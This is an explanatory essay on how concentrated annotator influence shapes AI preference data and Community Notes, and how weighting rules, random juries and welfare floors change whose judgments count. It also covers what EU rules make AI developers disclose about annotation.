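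Outsiders can use Community Notes' public data to test which raters decide which notes appear, but not how those raters influenced X's own AI writer. A developer could use Wikipedia's edit history to leave out the text of its most active editors, but would have to pre-train a language model again. Anthropic's early helpfulness comparisons are public, so Min and colleagues could flag individual labels, but outsiders can't add up the scores by annotator. Outsiders can ask current commercial models survey questions, but they can't retrain the models without particular annotators or find out who the annotators were.

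## Ways to limit concentration and what they cost

If an audit shows that a few annotators have too much influence, the developer can give their work less weight. A cap limits the total weight of each person's judgments to a fixed amount. Square-root weighting, a gentler method, multiplies each of a person's n judgments by 1/√n. Their total weight is then √n, so someone who does four times as much work has twice as much influence.

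The table applies both rules to the earlier group of ten raters, one of whom gave 55 ratings while the others gave 5 each.

| Rule | Busiest rater's share | Effective number of raters | Ratings' worth of information | Busiest rater's share after splitting into eleven accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 55% | 3.1 | 100 | 55% |
| Square-root weights | 27% | 7.6 | 76 | 55% |
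| Cap of 10 | 18% | 9.3 | 65 | 55% |

The fourth column shows how the cap reduces the information in the ratings. If all the ratings are independent and equally accurate, 100 ratings under the cap contain as much information as 65 equally weighted ones. If the developer discards the busiest rater's extra 45 ratings instead of reducing the weight of all 55 of that rater's ratings, 55 ratings remain in total.

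A cap on each person's contributions removes more data when a few people do most of the work. If 20 people made 80% of the 86,000 comparisons in the first part of Anthropic's early data, a cap of 1,000 per person would leave at most about 37,000. Replacing the rest would mean hiring more people, and Bai and colleagues thought the work from Mechanical Turk's wider pools was considerably worse. On Community Notes, a lifetime cap of 100 ratings per person would remove about two-thirds of the 184 million ratings that Nudo and colleagues counted. The average note would have fewer than 30 ratings instead of about 84, and many notes would take longer to get a verdict.

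Square-root weights keep every rating, but they work badly for Community Notes. A newcomer with 5 ratings would count about 32 times as much on any single note as a veteran with 5,000, which would help anyone who attacks the system with new accounts.

Both rules fail if the busiest rater can open more accounts. Eleven accounts with 5 ratings each look like eleven ordinary raters, but together they again have 55% of the influence. The rules work only if someone checks that every account belongs to a different person. This is easier for a company that pays its annotators than for a platform run on volunteers, where identity checks may put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

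Identity checks also don't stop real people from acting together. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that became Helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. A Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its status. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. Many displayed notes lose their status anyway, so the appeal may not have been the cause. But a per-person cap would not affect subscribers who each rated only one note.

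### Choosing raters at random

Random invitations make such campaigns harder because volunteers no longer choose which notes they rate. To protect against manipulation, X has announced a check for notes that are about to become Helpful but score significantly lower among randomly sampled raters. A large gap suggests that the people who sought out the note were unusually keen to see it displayed.

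That check guards against a group pushing a weak note through, but the people on the Telegram channel wanted to get an accurate note taken down. Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes attract polarized ratings, and random samples could help here too by offsetting them. If randomly invited raters still supported the note, X would have a reason to keep displaying it.

Small samples give only rough estimates. If 7 of 10 sampled raters approve of a note, approval in the group they come from could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If 70 of 100 approve, the range is 60% to 78%. A check that acts only on statistically significant gaps will therefore miss many moderate ones unless X invites a lot of people.

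Inviting people at random also doesn't guarantee that a random set of them will respond. If X invites 500 people from each of two camps, and 30% of the first and 10% of the second respond, the first camp supplies 75% of the ratings. X can sample only people who have joined Community Notes, so the ratings may not reflect the views of X's users or the public.

A developer can instead recruit an outside panel. Ali and colleagues looked for a balanced mix of genders, political views, ages, ethnic groups and countries, and had each participant rate five answers so that nobody could dominate the data. But five answers are too few to tell a careless participant from a dissenter, so the researchers used separate attention checks.

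Balancing a panel between groups doesn't capture all the disagreement within them. When people in the same gender, political or ethnic group rated toxicity, their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A panel with the right number of women may still miss much of the range of opinion among women, especially if the panel is small. A panel with equal numbers from each group also overrepresents small groups compared with a representative sample.

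### Juries of simulated annotators

Developers often have to work with data they already own, from annotators they can't choose again. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to change whose judgments count without collecting new labels:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator would label any item.
2. Decide who should sit on the jury. It might have six men and six women, split evenly among four ethnic groups.
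3. Draw annotators at random to fill the seats, predict their labels and average them.
4. Repeat this with many juries of the same composition and take the median of the averages.

With this method, someone who labelled 5,000 comments is one possible juror, just like someone who labelled 50. The method also finds the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a verdict, so the developer can see how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

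The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the dataset's own mix of annotators, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. When predicting the chosen jurors' ratings, the individual models had an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. The lower error makes it more likely that the new verdicts reflected the jurors' views, but it can't show that those verdicts were better.

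Giving seats to a small group can concentrate influence in a new way. Suppose five of a dataset's 1,000 annotators belong to a group that gets one of twelve seats. Each of those five has about 18 times the influence of any other annotator, and the effective number of annotators falls from 1,000 to about 450. If one of the five is careless, unusual, or a dissenter whom the model predicts badly, the resulting error affects every verdict.

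The method gives a lot of power to whoever composes the jury. Gordon and colleagues argue that anyone who takes a majority vote already makes this choice, usually without noticing. An explicit jury at least lets other people see the choice and object to it. The researchers describe the method as progress when a well-intentioned person uses it, but a company that wanted a particular verdict could look for a jury that would reach it.

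Modelling each annotator's preferences separately keeps the busiest annotators from outweighing the rest, but it can still exclude those who contribute least. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, used 15 interpretable features to estimate individual preferences between chatbot answers for 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. They left out anyone with fewer than 20 responses, about a third of the dataset's 3,603 annotators.

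### Rules that don't reward exaggeration

After estimating each person's preferences, a developer has to combine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume linear utility, meaning that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Someone might add 2 points for warmth and subtract 1 for length. The researchers measure a person's welfare by comparing the model's choices between two answers with a coin toss. If someone prefers answer A by 4 points and the model picks it 75% of the time, that person gains 4 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 1 point.

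Choosing the answer with the most total points rewards exaggeration. If two people each prefer A by 1 point and a third prefers B by 1.5, A wins by half a point. But the third person can make B win by claiming to prefer it by 3.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under either of two other rules:

- **Voting query by query** turns each person's preferences into a vote for one answer to each question. Exaggeration has no effect because only the side counts, and a vote for the answer someone likes less can never help the one they like more.
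- **Random dictatorship** picks one person at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. Those who are picked do best if they have reported their true preferences, and the reports of everyone else make no difference.

A single model that varies its answers can have the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a random dictatorship, or come as close to it as the developer likes. The developer therefore doesn't need to run a lottery or keep a model of each person.

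Ordinary RLHF can amount to such a lottery. Suppose utility is linear, annotators always choose the answer they prefer, the same mix of people labels every question, and the training questions match those the model later faces. The model then affects everyone's welfare as a random dictatorship would, with each annotator's chance of being picked equal to their share of the labels. Someone who gave 55% of the labels would in effect decide 55% of the time. A developer could instead give every account the same chance, but a person with eleven accounts would still be eleven times as likely to be picked as a person with one.

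Real annotators sometimes choose the answer they like slightly less, which makes exaggeration worthwhile again. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator who prefers answer A by one point would more than double their influence on the model by always picking it.

The proofs also require the developer to fix and announce in advance each person's chance of being picked. If a reputation score raised people's chances whenever they agreed with the consensus, they would have a reason to misreport. Alimohammadi and colleagues see a similar problem in Community Notes, where changing the voting rule would not remove the incentive as long as the score remained.

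Random dictatorship and majority vote also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people prefer A by 1 point and one prefers B by 100. Compared with a coin toss, always choosing B would leave the group 45.5 points better off in total. Random dictatorship chooses A 90% of the time and leaves the group 36.4 points worse off than the coin toss, while majority vote always chooses A and leaves it 45.5 points worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

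Lotteries also give rare views occasional control. If one annotator in twenty would help a user build a weapon, a model trained by random dictatorship would help in 5% of cases. A developer could exclude such requests from the lottery, but would then decide for itself which questions are too important to leave to the annotators.

### Setting a floor on harm

A developer can instead maximize total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a set floor. Suppose seven people prefer A by 1 point and three prefer B by 1 point:

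| Lowest welfare allowed for anyone | How often the model picks A | Welfare of each of the three | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | −0.5 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 75% | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Here, fully protecting the three eliminates the gain to the group as a whole. The loss can be smaller when a model answers many questions, because its answers can follow the minority's views on the questions the minority cares about most.

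Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best model under such a floor also maximizes a weighted total of everyone's welfare. People who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight, whatever their track record. The same method works for groups, although a floor on a group's total can hide harm to some of its members. People may also gain by misrepresenting their preferences, which the two voting rules are guaranteed to prevent.

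The researchers compared these approaches on real choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, they found that adding up preferences, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Floors limited that harm, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. A few people who needed the protection accounted for most of that fall.

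Random dictatorship lost some of the achievable welfare on all four datasets, but far less than in the worst case. When choices were close to deterministic, it also spread welfare most evenly. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed about how much they mattered, so there was less conflict. The food data came from only 19 people. The researchers calculated all these effects from estimated preferences and did not ask anyone to use models trained under the different rules.

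The linear-utility assumption may also fail. A linear utility can describe someone who likes long answers about medicine but short jokes only if the features distinguish the two cases. The Bradley–Terry formula also doesn't distinguish a person who chooses more consistently from one who cares more. A rule that adds up estimated preference strengths could therefore give more say to consistent annotators, much as a reliability weight would.

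### Equal say on values, skill on facts

Ignoring annotators' skill makes answers less accurate when a question has a right answer. Suppose a fifth of annotators are experts who are right 95% of the time, the rest are right 60% of the time, and everyone errs independently. The majority in a random panel of five is right about 80% of the time, and a random panel would need more than twenty people to match a single expert. If the developer knew everyone's accuracy, weighting each vote by the log-odds that the annotator is right would raise the five-person panel's accuracy to about 87%. But no weighting can make up for the lack of an expert, and a third of panels have none.

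Developers can limit this loss by using separate processes for different kinds of question, as Coyne recommends, with annotators weighted by skill on questions of fact and given equal votes on questions of value. They then have to collect judgments of fact and value separately, because an overall preference between two answers doesn't show whether the annotator objected to the stated dose of a medicine or to a preachy warning.

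Annotators can judge different qualities of an answer separately. Ali and colleagues collected separate ratings for five qualities and found that people also rated 20.8% of emotionally aware answers as toxic. On any one quality, raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Ali and colleagues cite Kraus and Kroll's framework for telling meaningful disagreement from noise, which recommends preserving disagreement when a task involves personal values.

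Questions of fact aren't always easy to separate from questions of value. Gordon and colleagues list medical diagnosis and misinformation, along with toxic comments, among the tasks on which groups may disagree irreconcilably. They cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous about only half of the web pages they checked. Some of those disagreements may have been about evidence, and others about how misleading a page must be to count as misinformation.

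Medical labels can also mix factual estimates with value judgments. A doctor who calls a scan "suspicious" has estimated the chance of cancer and also decided how high a chance justifies another test. A score based on agreement would penalize an unusually cautious doctor, even one whose estimates were excellent. The developer could instead ask doctors for a probability, score them against later diagnoses, and let patients or the public help choose the threshold for further testing.

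Somebody still has to classify the questions, and a company could call a disputed question factual to favor annotators who share its view. One safeguard is to calculate the result with equal weights and again with skill weights. If the results match, the classification doesn't affect the verdict. If they differ, the company could publish the difference or ask a representative panel to classify the question.

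### What EU law makes companies disclose

The European Union requires companies to document general-purpose AI models, but its standard form has no question about how much weight each annotator had. The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act.

One item does mention annotation. As reproduced by Dastra, a compliance-software company, it covers how a company obtained and selected its data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data". A thorough company might explain how it tested and dismissed annotators. Another could write that contractors compared answers under written guidelines, without saying how many there were or how they shared the work. The form's sample description of a training process includes "a dataset of human preferences" but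 not whose preferences they were.

Few people will see even these descriptions. The EU's AI Office can ask only for items it strictly needs, and must keep what it receives confidential. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. Under the EU AI Act, businesses that build on a model are entitled to other details, including its intended tasks and acceptable uses. Companies must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes this as a list of the main data collections with a narrative account of other sources. The list could show that a company used a particular preference dataset, but not that 20 people had produced most of it.

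Confidentiality protects trade secrets, can protect annotators' privacy, and makes a scoring system harder to manipulate. Truong and colleagues used the published Community Notes algorithm to work out how many coordinated raters could hide a note. An attacker could do the same, but publication also let researchers find the weakness and warn people about it. Although X publishes the algorithm, it develops the code privately and exports it to the public repository when it deploys an update, so outsiders may not see a new rule until it is in force.

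A regulator could audit a company's data without publishing it, but would need records of individual judgments as well as the form. Companies that follow the code must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. That rule covers descriptions of the data, so a company could comply and still delete the individual records before an auditor asked for them.
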